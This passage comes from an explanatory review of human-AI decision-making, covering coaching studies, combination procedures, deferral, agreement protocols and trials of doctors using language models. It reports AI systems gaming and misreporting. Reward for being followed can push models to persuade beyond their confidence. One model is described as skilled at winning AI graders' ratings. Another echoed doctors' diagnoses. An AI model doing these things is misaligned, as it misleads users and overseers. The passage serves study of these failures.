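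Later models still produce few questions. In *DIGITAL COACH*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI coaches teaching beginners to use programs such as Excel and Blender. They recorded 72 sessions between human experts and learners, and 36 sessions in which Google's Gemini 3 Flash coached ten other learners. Requests for information made up 7% of what the human coaches said and 2% of what the model produced.

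The learners had to keep the model informed. With the model, 20% of their remarks supplied information and 29% were questions, compared with 9% and 13% with a human coach. One learner had to say they were done before the model would go on to the next step. A coach that asks too little can therefore also tire people, because they have to guess what information it lacks. Six of the ten learners also found the model too wordy and too full of technical terms, so adding questions without shortening the instructions would probably have annoyed them.

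Learners with human coaches improved by 55 percentage points on a practical test, from 33% to 88%, and those with the model improved by 32 points, from 13% to 45%. It is unclear how much of this difference arose because the model asked too few questions. Unlike the model, human coaches could draw on the learner's screen and take control of it. The model also often misread the screen. DigitalCoach reports 294 breakdowns in the model's sessions. In 41% of them the model misinterpreted what was on the screen, and in 32% it repeated an instruction that hadn't worked. Much of the information the model lacked was already on the screen, so a model with better vision would have had less to ask.

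The researchers also gave six models a list of coaching methods, including clarifying questions, and told them to choose the most suitable ones. This hardly changed how most of the models coached. Together with the modest effect of instructions in CollabLLM, it suggests that developers will have to train models to ask good questions instead of just telling them to.

Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted it to do. This is one commentator's impression rather than a measurement, but a clarifying question would be most valuable in the situation he describes.

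### Training for the team's result

CollabLLM is one example of training a model on how well people do with it instead of how well it does alone. The two can conflict. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* cites 2019 work by Bansal and colleagues showing that an update can make an AI more accurate but make the team using it perform worse, because people come to rely on it too much.

An update that makes the AI more accurate can also make the team less accurate if people keep relying on the AI in the same way. Suppose a person and an AI judge 100 videos, 50 sharp and 50 blurry. The AI is right on 45 of the sharp videos and 25 of the blurry ones, or 70 in total. On her own, the person is right on 35 of the blurry ones, so she follows the AI on sharp videos and her own judgment on blurry ones, and the team gets 80 right. After an update, the AI is right on 41 sharp videos and 33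 blurry ones. The AI's score rises from 70 to 74, but the team's falls from 80 to 76 because the AI has become less accurate on the sharp videos, the only ones where she uses it.

The update would score better under ordinary training but worse under training on her final answers, because she loses a right answer when the AI errs on a sharp video but not when it errs on a blurry one. Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar made an early case for this second kind of training in *Learning to Complement Humans* (2020). They proposed training a model on the errors of the whole system, so that it concentrates on the cases people find hard. In their design, the software decides when to consult a person, which avoids the problem of people ignoring good advice or accepting bad advice.

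When a person makes the final decision, the best model depends on how she responds to it. If she copied the AI on every video, she would get 74 right with the update and 70 without it. A hospital that chose a specialized model to suit its current radiologists could therefore get worse results if they later accepted more of its output, as the radiologists using the embolism software did over two years.

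People may also change how much evidence they gather. A developer who trains a model on records of doctors' unaided judgments assumes that the doctors will notice the same things when they use the model. In theoretical work, Chen, Lin and Huang show that advice can lead people to stop looking for evidence, and that making advice easier to interpret can make their decisions worse. To catch such effects, developers would have to collect new decisions from people using each version of the model. Because this is slow and expensive, simulated users are attractive despite their faults.

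There is little direct evidence that people do better with a model trained on what they miss. In the house-price experiment, the model that added more to people's knowledge had no clear advantage, but the two models differed only in the features they could use, so the experiment didn't test a change in what training rewards. CollabLLM trained a model to improve the result that the person and model reach together, but its best evidence from real people is about how satisfied they were and how much time they spent.

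### Rewarding a model for being followed

Developers may be tempted to reward a model for giving advice that users accept or like, rather than advice that leads to right decisions. They can see users' reactions immediately, but checking whether a decision was right can take years or be impossible.

In the earlier example of 100 disagreements, a person did best by following the AI only on the 50 sharp videos. If the developer rewards the AI each time she takes its advice, the AI can double its reward from 50 to 100 by persuading her to take it every time, but her score then falls from 80 to 60. Training on this reward gives the AI no incentive to indicate that its answer on a blurry video is a guess.

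Steyvers and colleagues suggest that something like this has already happened. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's choices between possible replies, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed ones. This training could make explanations more convincing than the model's internal confidence justifies. In their experiment, longer explanations raised readers' trust without helping them spot errors. The researchers also suggest another possible cause: once a model has selected an answer, it generates whatever text best fits that answer. They tested neither explanation, and a developer would need to know which is right, because changing the reward might not fix the second problem.

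The danger remains when an AI judge replaces human raters, because the model can learn to produce what the judge rates highly, which may not be what the user intended. Mowshowitz has the impression that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at getting high ratings from AI graders.

Rewarding correct final decisions is safer, but it doesn't fully remove the incentive to persuade. A person who follows the AI on a random 60 of the 100 disagreements gets 52 right. If the AI persuaded her to follow it every time, she would get 60 right, so the team's reward would rise even though she had learned nothing about when to trust it. This is an improvement on the training cases, but the same persuasion would make her less accurate if the model were later used mostly on blurry videos, where its answers are usually wrong but its explanations would be just as persuasive.

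A developer could instead reward the model for the accuracy of what the person believes. Suppose the evidence supports a 60% chance of rain, and the AI convinces the woman with the umbrella that the chance is 95%. She takes the umbrella, as she would have at 60%, so a reward based on her decision would be the same either way. If the reward depended on the Brier score of her belief, exaggerating would reduce the reward on average, and the model would do best by leaving her as sure as the evidence warrants. This still requires knowing the truth for many training cases and asking people for their beliefs before and after they read the advice. Simulated readers would be cheaper, but training with them would work only if long, confident explanations misled them as easily as they mislead people.

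## Combining human and AI judgments made independently

A doctor and an AI could judge each scan separately, and a fixed procedure could then combine their answers. The AI's explanations couldn't mislead the doctor, who would never see them. The doctor would also no longer have to decide when to believe the AI, which people did badly in most of the experiments.

### A second person breaks the tie

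Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared ordinary advice-taking with one such procedure, the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge a case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides. This gives the same result as a majority vote among two people and the AI, but it needs the second person only when the first two judgments differ.

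The researchers simulated the procedure using ten existing datasets, which contain 41,809 judgments by 1,229 people, some made with an AI's advice and some without. The cases included skin lesions, colonoscopy videos, deepfakes, news headlines, online reviews and predictions of re-arrest. For each case, the researchers formed every possible pair of people who had answered without help and worked out what the procedure would have decided.

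The procedure was more accurate than advice-taking in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.3. In four datasets, the difference, taken alone, could be due to chance. The procedure needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset (one passage of the paper gives the range as 22% to 49%).

Some of the gain may come from adding a second person rather than from keeping the judgments independent. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by largely the same team, partly addresses this. On six datasets, the procedure was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and used 28% to 44% fewer people. The AI therefore contributed more than another person would have. But neither paper compares the procedure with two people who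 both see the AI's advice, which would be a fairer test of whether independence helps.

A real tie-breaker might also behave differently from the people in the data, because she would know that a colleague and the software had disagreed and that the case was therefore probably hard. The first person might take less care if she knew that someone else would settle the difficult cases.

### What happens in the disagreements

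The procedure and advice-taking can differ only when the first person and the AI disagree. On average across the ten datasets, only the AI was right in 21% of all cases, and only the person was right in 13%. The table shows how many of these 34 cases per hundred each policy gets right.

| Who settles the disagreement | AI right (21 cases) | AI wrong (13 cases) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first person, after seeing the advice | 7.1 (34%) | 10.4 (80%) | 17.5 |
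| A second person | 14.9 (71%) | 6.1 (47%) | 21.0 |
| Always the AI | 21 | 0 | 21 |
| Always the first person, ignoring the AI | 0 | 13 | 13 |

People who saw the advice mostly kept their own answer, so they missed two thirds of the AI's useful corrections. A second person had no earlier answer to defend, so she sided with the AI about twice as often when it was right. She was much worse at rejecting the AI's answer when it was wrong, probably because the cases an AI gets wrong are often hard for people too. The procedure still gave better results overall because the AI was right in most of the disagreements.

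In the table, the procedure leads advice-taking by 3.5 points, somewhat less than the published 4.45. The percentages are rounded, and in four of the ten datasets different people answered with and without advice, so the researchers had to infer how often people changed their minds.

More importantly, the procedure gets no more of these cases right than someone who copies the AI every time. The paper's comparison with the AI alone shows that this average combines two situations. The procedure narrowed the gap where advised people were less accurate than the AI, and increased their lead where they were already more accurate.

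A formula helps to tell these situations apart. Suppose each person is right with probability h and the AI with probability m, and all their errors are independent. The procedure is right if both people would be right, or if just one of them would be and the AI is too:

accuracy = h² + 2h(1 − h)m

In the earlier video example, the person was right 70% of the time and the AI 80%. The procedure would be right on 82.6% of the videos and need an average of 1.38 people per video. A majority vote of three such people would be right on 78.4%. Even if the third person voted only when the first two disagreed, the vote would need an average of 2.42 people per video.

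If errors are independent, the procedure beats the AI alone when the AI's odds of being right are lower than the square of one person's odds. Someone who is right 70% of the time has odds of 7 to 3. Squared, those odds are 49 to 9, which is an 84.5% chance of being right. Two such people who agree should therefore overrule an AI that is right 80% of the time, but not one that is right 90% of the time.

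In practice, errors overlap, which lowers that limit. In all six datasets of *The hybrid confirmation tree*, the procedure was less accurate than the AI alone, even for predictions of re-arrest, where the AI was only slightly more accurate than people. In five of the six, people's answers were more strongly related to each other's than to the AI's, after adjusting for accuracy. When two people make the same mistake, they outvote an AI that is right. The researchers defend the procedure partly on the grounds that at least one person approves every decision, but this doesn't establish whether a person is needed at all.

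### Too cautious, and poor at spotting errors

Berger and colleagues use signal detection theory to explain why advised people fell short. Psychologists developed the theory to study how people pick out faint signals from noise. Here, correct advice is the signal and wrong advice is the noise. The theory treats how well people distinguish the two separately from how readily they accept advice of any kind, which is roughly the distinction between discrimination loss and reliance loss.

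Let z(p) be the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. If H is how often a person accepts correct advice that contradicts her, and F is how often she accepts wrong advice, then

discrimination = z(H) − z(F)

response bias = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A discrimination of zero means a person accepts right and wrong advice equally often, and a positive bias means they tend to reject advice. The average rates of 34% and 20% give a discrimination of about 0.43 and a bias of about 0.63, so people were poor at telling right advice from wrong and reluctant to change their minds.

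By the same formulas, an advised person with the same discrimination but no bias would get about 19.9 of the 34 disagreements right instead of 17.5. If she kept her present caution, her discrimination would have to more than double, to about 1.05, to match the tie-breaker's 21. Without getting better at spotting errors, she could get at most about 21.5 right, by accepting about 90% of the advice that contradicts her, which is hardly different from copying the AI.

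The researchers used each dataset's accuracies and these two measures to predict whether the procedure or advice-taking would do better. They were right in 37 of 41 comparisons. These included studies where the AI explained its answers, and separate results for stronger and weaker participants.

The procedure fails when people can do little better than guess. On the hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. The formula gives the procedure an accuracy of about 69.5%, because a tie-breaker who is nearly guessing rejects about half of the AI's corrections. People who saw the AI's answer along with a statement of its accuracy did 6 points better than the procedure. In 16 comparisons with AI explanations or similar help, the procedure did better in 11 and about equally well in two, and the three in which it did worse were all on hotel reviews.

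The tie-breaker's accuracy matters a great deal. In the five studies where the same people answered with and without advice, the researchers sorted participants into thirds by their unaided accuracy. When someone from the strongest third broke the ties, the weakest third did 17 points better than they had with advice, and the strongest third did 5.6 points better. With a tie-breaker from the weakest third, every group did slightly worse than with advice. A hospital could therefore have junior doctors make the first judgment and ask a senior doctor only about cases where the junior doctor and the AI disagree.

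This procedure would reduce the number of readings in Europe, where guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram. It would add work, however, in a clinic where one doctor decides alone.

A hospital can also choose which errors to avoid by changing the probability threshold above which the software calls a lesion malignant. If the software calls every lesion malignant, the final answer is "malignant" whenever at least one person says so, and if it never does, both people must say so. Thresholds in between allow compromises that aren't possible with a majority vote of people alone.

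### Why no fixed rule is always safe

The tie-breaker procedure needs no records of how the people and the AI have performed together. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that no rule of this kind is safe in every situation.

The theorem applies to two or more judges who each give a calibrated probability that the answer to a question is yes. Working alone, each would answer yes above 50% and no below it. A collaboration strategy is any fixed rule that turns the judges' probabilities into a yes or a no. The strategy is reliable if, on every possible set of cases, it is at least as accurate as the least accurate judge. It is non-collaborative if it gives the same judge's answer in every case where no judge reports exactly 0% or 100%. (If that judge reports exactly 50%, the strategy must give the same answer each time.) The theorem is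 that every reliable strategy is non-collaborative.

A small example based on their proof has 28 videos, six of them fake.

| Number of videos | Person's probability of fake | AI's probability of fake | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 25% | Fake |
| 3 | 25% | 60% | Fake |
| 2 | 60% | 0% | Genuine |
| 2 | 0% | 60% | Genuine |
| 9 | 25% | 0% | Genuine |
| 9 | 0% | 25% | Genuine |

Both judges are perfectly calibrated. The person gives five videos a 60% chance of being fake, and three of them are. The person gives another twelve a 25% chance, and three of those are fake. Each judge alone gets 23 videos right. The average of their probabilities is never above 50%, so averaging calls every video genuine and gets only 22 right. Following whichever judge is further from 50% gives the same answers.

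Someone who knew the joint pattern would get all 28 right, because in this set a 60% together with a 25% always means a fake. But that can't be a general rule either. Both judges could be calibrated on another set of videos where the same two numbers always mean that the video is genuine, because calibration doesn't determine what one judge's forecast means once the other's is known.

Peng and colleagues prove this by constructing such sets. For each judge that the rule sometimes departs from, they build cases where departing is a mistake, and add others that keep every judge calibrated. They then combine these sets into one on which the rule is less accurate than every judge.

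This worst-case result implies that a majority vote will sometimes do worse than every one of its voters, but not that this happens often. In the ten datasets, the tie-breaker procedure did well. The result also applies only when performance is measured by the number of right answers. If the payoff is squared error, averaging is safe in the theorem's sense, because the average of two forecasts can't have a larger expected squared error than the worse of the two.

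Peng and colleagues describe one exception and two ways to avoid the problem. Under the exception, a team can make one judge the default and let the other overrule it only when she is completely certain. Being 95% sure isn't enough, because a judge who is right 95% of the time when she is 95% sure may still be wrong in most of the cases where the other judge disagrees.

One way to combine the judgments is to rely on their errors being independent. Condorcet showed in 1785 that if several judges are each better than chance and err independently, a majority vote is more accurate than any one of them. But nobody can guarantee that a doctor and software reading the same scan will err independently. The other way is to learn from past cases how the two judgments vary together. This requires records of both judgments and the truth, the same data that an analyst needs to estimate complementary information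 value.

### How large can the gain be?

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, try to calculate how different the two judges' errors must be for a team to outperform its better member. They conclude that the correlation between the errors must be below a threshold. For two equally accurate judges who do little better than guess, the threshold is about the same as their accuracy, roughly 0.5. The theory covers any rule that combines two answers and the confidence attached to each, but not conversations in which the partners come up with new answers.

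The threshold falls as the number of options increases. The researchers divide it by the square root of one less than the number of options, so with 16 options it is about a quarter as high as with two. For a dataset in which people and AI models sorted images into 16 categories, they predicted a threshold of 0.19 and observed 0.20.

The bounds are less reliable for accurate judges, who matter most in practice. The paper gives a correlation threshold of 0.8 for two judges who are each right 80% of the time. But its formula gives 3.2 at that accuracy, though a correlation can't exceed 1, and a footnote limits the formula to judges whose accuracy is near chance.

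The claim that gains are impossible above the threshold also seems too strong. In the standard form of the signal detection model, where both judges' signals have bell-shaped errors, pooling the signals of two equally good judges helps at any correlation below 1. If each is right 80% of the time and their mistakes have a correlation of about 0.83, pooling raises their accuracy to about 80.2%. A safer conclusion is that the gain there is too small to be worth a second judge's time. The theory also predicts larger gains when one judge is much better than the other at recognizing its own mistakes.

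### Cases that look the same to an algorithm

Few patients are exactly alike, so a hospital that wants to learn the joint pattern needs to know which patients to group together. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) look for groups of patients whom algorithms can't tell apart, and check whether doctors can.

They start with the class of algorithms that a hospital could realistically use. A group of cases is indistinguishable for that class if, within the group, every algorithm's predictions are almost unrelated to the truth. Formally, for every algorithm f in the class,

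|Cov(f(X), Y)| ≤ α

where X is what the algorithm sees, Y is the truth, α is a small number, and the covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together within the group. The algorithms may know that patients in the group have a high risk on average, but they can't tell which of them are ill. If a doctor's judgments do vary with the truth inside the group, she is using something that the algorithms miss.

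The method sorts past cases into such groups, and then predicts the truth in each group from the expert's judgment with a simple linear formula. Alur and colleagues prove that, in every group,

error using the expert + 4 × Cov(expert, truth)² ≤ error of any algorithm in the class + 2α

where the errors are average squared errors. Suppose half the patients in a group are ill, and a doctor is right about 70% of the ill ones and 70% of the healthy ones. An algorithm that can't separate them can do no better than say 50% for each, for an error of 0.25. The doctor's covariance with the truth is 0.10, so using her judgment lowers the error by at least 4 × 0.10², or 0.04. If her judgments were unrelated to the truth in some other group, the formula would give them no weight there.

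They applied the method to 500 chest X-rays, eight algorithms from a public competition and three radiologists. The radiologists were about as good as the algorithms overall at detecting atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. But for 148 of the X-rays (29.6%), all eight algorithms detected it. In this group, the first radiologist correctly cleared 42.9% of the healthy patients while identifying 84.0% of those with atelectasis.

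This shows that the radiologist had information the algorithms had missed, but using it hardly raised the number of right answers. The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung and 42 did not. The algorithms called all 148 positive, so they were right about 106. The first radiologist was right about 107, because she correctly ruled out a collapsed lung in 18 patients but missed one in 17 others. The second radiologist was right about 97. Whether their judgments are worth using depends on how much worse a missed collapse is than a false alarm.

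The radiologists saw only the X-ray, so the information they added was in the image, and a better algorithm might find it. Doctors who examine the patient could also learn things that no algorithm can extract from an image. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* therefore treats the result as a lower limit on what doctors could add.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, studied doctors who did see their patients. The doctors had to decide whether to admit each of 3,617 people who had come to emergency departments with bleeding in the gut. The study compared their decisions with a standard risk score based on nine facts, such as blood pressure and pulse. Doctors admitted 86% of the patients, but only about 42% of all patients went on to need urgent treatment, die within 30 days or return to hospital after being sent home.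 Judged by those outcomes, the doctors were right 55% of the time, while admitting only patients with a score above 7 would have been right 79% of the time.

The doctors nevertheless knew things that the score didn't contain. Among patients with the same score, those whom doctors admitted were generally more likely to have one of these bad outcomes. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) makes the general point that an expert can be much less accurate than an algorithm and still have information that no algorithm could get from its inputs.

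The doctors' accuracy was also low partly because they treated failing to admit a patient who needed it as a worse error than admitting one who didn't. They admitted 99% of the patients who turned out to need it, while the more accurate rule would have admitted only 73%.

### Letting the system choose who judges

Once a hospital knows for which groups of patients doctors' judgments add information to an algorithm's, its software can assign each case to the algorithm or to a doctor, which computer scientists call deferral. In the emergency departments, the system could use the risk score alone for groups where doctors' decisions add nothing to it, and ask a doctor about the others. Alur, Laine and colleagues reduced more than 5,000 combinations of patient characteristics to seven groups, which makes such a policy simple enough to write down.

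With deferral, the system decides when to rely on the AI, a decision people find hard when the AI advises them. In the earlier example of 100 disagreements, the AI was good on sharp videos and bad on blurry ones. A system that sends only the blurry videos to the person gets the ideal score of 80, even if she has no idea when to trust the AI.

The disadvantage is that each case gets only one judgment. In the video example with independent errors, the person's verdict adds a little to the AI's on every video. A system that must choose one verdict, with no other information about the videos, would always choose the AI's and lose that gain.

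*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* also points out that methods for learning when to defer treat the person's behaviour as fixed. A radiologist who receives only the scans that are difficult for the software may judge them differently from the radiologists in the training data, who also saw easy ones.

In many hospitals, doctors choose when to use the software. One doctor may ignore a risk score for patients with high blood pressure, and another for patients over 65. The best score for the first doctor is the one that works best on patients without high blood pressure, which may not be the best for the second. Alur, Raghavan and Shah prove that a single score can be nearly the best for every doctor, as long as each doctor follows fairly simple rules for when to ignore it and doesn't ignore it nearly all the time.

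### Exchanging predictions until they agree

A person and an AI could combine what they know by sharing all their evidence, but a doctor can't easily put a patient's reaction to touch into a form that software can use. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) studies conversations in which the two exchange only predictions. The model gives a probability, the person replies with hers, the model revises its own, and they continue until the two probabilities are within a chosen margin of each other.

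In the video example, the AI might begin with an 80% chance that a video is fake. A person who knows how reliable she and the AI are would reply with 63.2% if she leaned towards genuine, or 90.3% if she leaned towards fake. The AI can accept either number because each already combines both judgments. One exchange is enough to reach the ideal payoff, even though neither has described what they saw in the video.

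The idea goes back to Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that two perfectly rational people cannot continue to disagree if they start from the same beliefs and know each other's current estimates. Collina and colleagues replace perfect rationality with a weaker condition, conversation calibration. Each party's predictions must be right on average across all the cases where it made the same prediction in reply to the same prediction from the other party. For example, among all the videos where the AI has just predicted 80% and the person replies 60%, 60% must turn out to be fake. Collina and colleagues also give a method that makes any predictive model meet this condition, whoever the other party is.

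The condition guarantees that the conversations end. When a calibrated reply differs from the previous prediction, the average squared error falls by the average squared difference between the two. If more than a share δ of conversations still have a gap larger than ε, each round reduces this error by at least δε². The error is always between 0 and 1, so this can happen for at most 1/(δε²) rounds.

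That guarantee allows up to 1,000 rounds for the two estimates to come within 10 percentage points of each other in 90% of conversations, which is impractical for a doctor. If the two exchange only their recommended actions, such as "admit" or "send home", the limit falls to 1/(δε), or 100 rounds, where ε is now the largest payoff loss either would expect from taking the other's advice. Real conversations could be far shorter, as in the video example.

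The person must also meet the condition, which is a harder problem. The radiologists who saw an AI's probabilities were far from meeting it, since they often raised their estimates when they should have lowered them. The method can correct what the model contributes, but it can't stop a person from counting the same evidence twice.

The two can also agree without having pooled everything they know. In the earlier coin example, two parties who each see one coin will both say 50%, so they agree at once, although they could be certain if they shared what they saw.

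Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, identify a condition that rules out such cases: if some prediction based on both parties' evidence would beat a constant guess, a prediction based on one party's evidence alone must also beat it, if only slightly. The coins don't meet this condition, but evidence that simply adds up does, because a sum can't be related to the truth unless at least one of its parts is. When the condition holds and both parties make good use of their own evidence in each round, exchanging predictions makes them at least as accurate as the best predictor in a chosen class of predictors that see all the evidence.

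What a human and an AI tell each other can matter as much as how long they talk. In the earlier example of a rare disease, treatment is justified only if both the doctor and the AI flag the patient. If both do and they exchange probabilities, the second to speak can work out that the patient should be treated. If they instead exchange only recommendations, each will start with "don't treat", so they will agree immediately and the patient will go untreated.

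## The argument for letting the AI decide alone

A hospital whose doctors make poor use of an AI's information could also let the AI decide without them. In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argued in *JAMA*, a leading American medical journal, that this may soon give patients the best care for some medical tasks. They called their article *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*

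### The argument and its authors

The argument, which Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) and epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarize, has two premises and a conclusion:

1. AI alone is already better than doctors, or soon will be, at five cognitive tasks: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatments and managing chronic diseases.
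2. When AI alone is consistently better at a task than people alone, it is also better than people working with AI.
3. A doctor who reviews the AI's decisions on such a task will therefore tend to make care worse, so regulators should not require the review.

The authors expect autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030. They exclude work that robots can't do alone, such as surgery and delivering babies, and also radiology, where they accept that AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors.

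Three of the four have business interests in the field. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online clinic that uses AI, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. Emanuel, a bioethicist, is a partner at an investment firm that invests in healthcare companies, according to *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile commentary in The Medical Republic. Prasad, who finds the article's central claim plausible, replies that most *JAMA* essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. These interests are a good reason to check how the authors chose their evidence, though they don't make the argument wrong.

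The conclusion also depends on two assumptions that the list leaves out: that better scores on these tasks mean healthier patients, and that accuracy is the only reason to have a doctor review a decision.

### Is AI better at the five tasks?

The evidence for letting the AI decide alone is strong for diagnosis from a written description. On 377 complex cases, OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first 60% of the time, while 20 internists did so 15.9% of the time on a subset of 302. On 56 difficult cases, Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as doctors. That test probably exaggerates the AI's lead, because the doctors had no colleagues, textbooks or internet access.

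AI's lead over doctors has been smaller on real hospital notes. Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* describes a test of OpenAI's o1-preview on 76 cases from a Boston emergency department, using the notes that staff make when a patient arrives. The model gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of cases, while two senior doctors did so in 55% and 50%.

There is less evidence about looking after patients over time. Emanuel and his co-authors cite a 2023 trial in which people with type 2 diabetes adjusted their insulin with the help of a voice-based AI. Patients who used the AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. But adjusting one drug by a known rule is a much narrower job than managing a patient with several diseases.

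### When review does more harm than good

Emanuel, quoted in Southwick's *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), says a doctor's review could lower accuracy because, as an AI gets better, a doctor who overrules it is more likely to introduce an error than correct one.

Suppose an AI makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 99.9% of them right, leaving 10 errors. A doctor who catches half of the errors corrects five decisions. If she also overrules more than five of the 9,990 right decisions, her review lowers accuracy. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, she could correct 1,000 errors and would come out ahead unless she spoiled at least 1,000 of the 8,000 right decisions. In general, her review raises accuracy only if

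(share of wrong decisions she overrules) / (share of right decisions she overrules) > m / (1 − m)

where m is the AI's accuracy. At 80% the ratio must be above 4, and at 99.9% it must be above 999.

This supports Emanuel's point about very accurate systems, but the formula counts every error equally. If each of the five errors she catches would have killed someone, and each decision she spoils leads only to an unnecessary blood test, her review is worth having even if she spoils fifty. A hospital therefore needs to know which errors doctors catch as well as how many.

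The main evidence that people fall on the wrong side of this line is the 2024 meta-analysis, in which teams did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger partner. Medical Economics quotes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which concluded that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform AI alone. That claim is weaker than the premise, since those teams may have done as well as the AI. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes what appears to be the same review and adds that teams did better when doctors considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one partner finished and handed the case to the other.

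The *JAMA* article is also inconsistent about old evidence. It dismisses a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. But most of the article's own evidence about teams comes from systems at least as old. That evidence could still hold if people's habits change more slowly than models do, which may be true, but doctors have also had time to learn how to use chatbots.

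Their comparison with chess has a different weakness. By 2017, computers playing alone had overtaken the best teams of people and computers. But a human partner has no facts to add in chess, because the program sees the whole board, while a doctor who has examined the patient may know several things the AI doesn't.

### Trials of doctors with language models

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) ran the trial that best supports the *JAMA* argument, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. They gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All the doctors could use their usual resources, and half could also use ChatGPT with GPT-4. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor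 was in.

Doctors' median score was 76% with ChatGPT and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Most of the points were for reasoning, so this is not the share of diagnoses it got right. A model can write out the evidence for and against three diagnoses in seconds, while a doctor with about nine minutes per case may leave some of it out. The 92% also comes from only three attempts at each of the six cases, and the 95% interval for GPT-4's lead over doctors without ChatGPT ran from 2 to 30 points.

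A second trial by much the same group had a different result. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, later published in *Nature Medicine* (2025), tested 92 doctors on five written cases about what to do for a patient, where there is often no single right answer. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it (95% interval 2.7 to 10.2) and spent about two minutes longer on each case. GPT-4 alone also did better than the unaided doctors and about as well as the doctors who used it, so adding a doctor caused no measurable loss in score.

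Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate*, reused the six diagnostic cases with a new procedure. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case itself, list where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor, and critique each diagnosis. Of the 70 doctors, 27 saw the AI's analysis before answering, and 43 answered first and could then revise. Doctors who saw the analysis first averaged 85%. Those who answered first averaged 75% before seeing it and 82% after. The AI alone averaged 87%.

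Doctors using a newer model still did worse than the model alone. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, doctors given difficult kidney cases included the right diagnosis among their top three 57.5% of the time with AI and 37.2% of the time without it. GPT-5 alone did so 77.1% of the time.

The table compares these results in percentage points. The last row counts correct diagnoses and the others use rubric scores, so the sizes are only roughly comparable.

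| Task and procedure | Model tested alone | Doctors' gain from AI | Doctors' shortfall from AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, free use of ChatGPT | GPT-4 | 2 | 16 |
| Management, free use of ChatGPT | GPT-4 | 6.5 | about 0 |
| Diagnosis, AI's analysis first | GPT-4 with instructions | 10 | 2 |
| Diagnosis, AI's analysis second | GPT-4 with instructions | 7 | 5 |
| Kidney cases, AI suggestions | GPT-5 | 20 | 20 |

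AI help raised doctors' scores in every row, though the gain in the first row may be due to chance. Doctors with AI did not outperform the AI alone in any row. The premise that adding a person lowers performance therefore looks roughly right for these trials, but the loss varies from almost nothing to 20 points.

### Why the results differ

One likely reason is the way the model was given the case. Goh and colleagues refined their own prompt over several attempts before they tested GPT-4 alone, whereas the doctors had no training and wrote whatever they liked. In the later trial, a researcher showed doctors how to paste the whole case into the system, so the model always had all the details. Missing details were a large part of the problem in the Oxford trial of medical chatbots.

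Fewer doctors in the later trial were also new to generative AI. In the ChatGPT group of the 2024 trial, five of the 25 doctors had never used the chatbot and another four had used it only once. In the later trial, only six of the 70 doctors had never used generative AI. Everett and colleagues acknowledge this difference. Because of it, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new procedure. In the 2024 data, doctors who used ChatGPT more than once a month scored about 5 points higher with it than without it. The others gained nothing, but the groups were too small to support a firm conclusion.

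The doctors may also have stuck to their first impression or dismissed correct suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the 2024 trial tested none of these explanations. The kidney trial provides some evidence. Doctors there rarely replaced a right answer with a wrong one after seeing the AI's, so most of their shortfall must have come from useful suggestions they didn't adopt. Psychologists find that people discount advice of all kinds in the same way.

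Everett and colleagues also found that the model's diagnoses shifted towards the doctor's when it could see them, even though they had told it to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer. Its list included all three of a doctor's diagnoses 3% of the time when it saw only the case, and 48% of the time when it also saw the doctor's answer. A second opinion that copies the first adds little information, and a doctor who takes the agreement as confirmation will be too confident. Software could prevent this by sending the model the case before the doctor's answer, instead of relying on an instruction.

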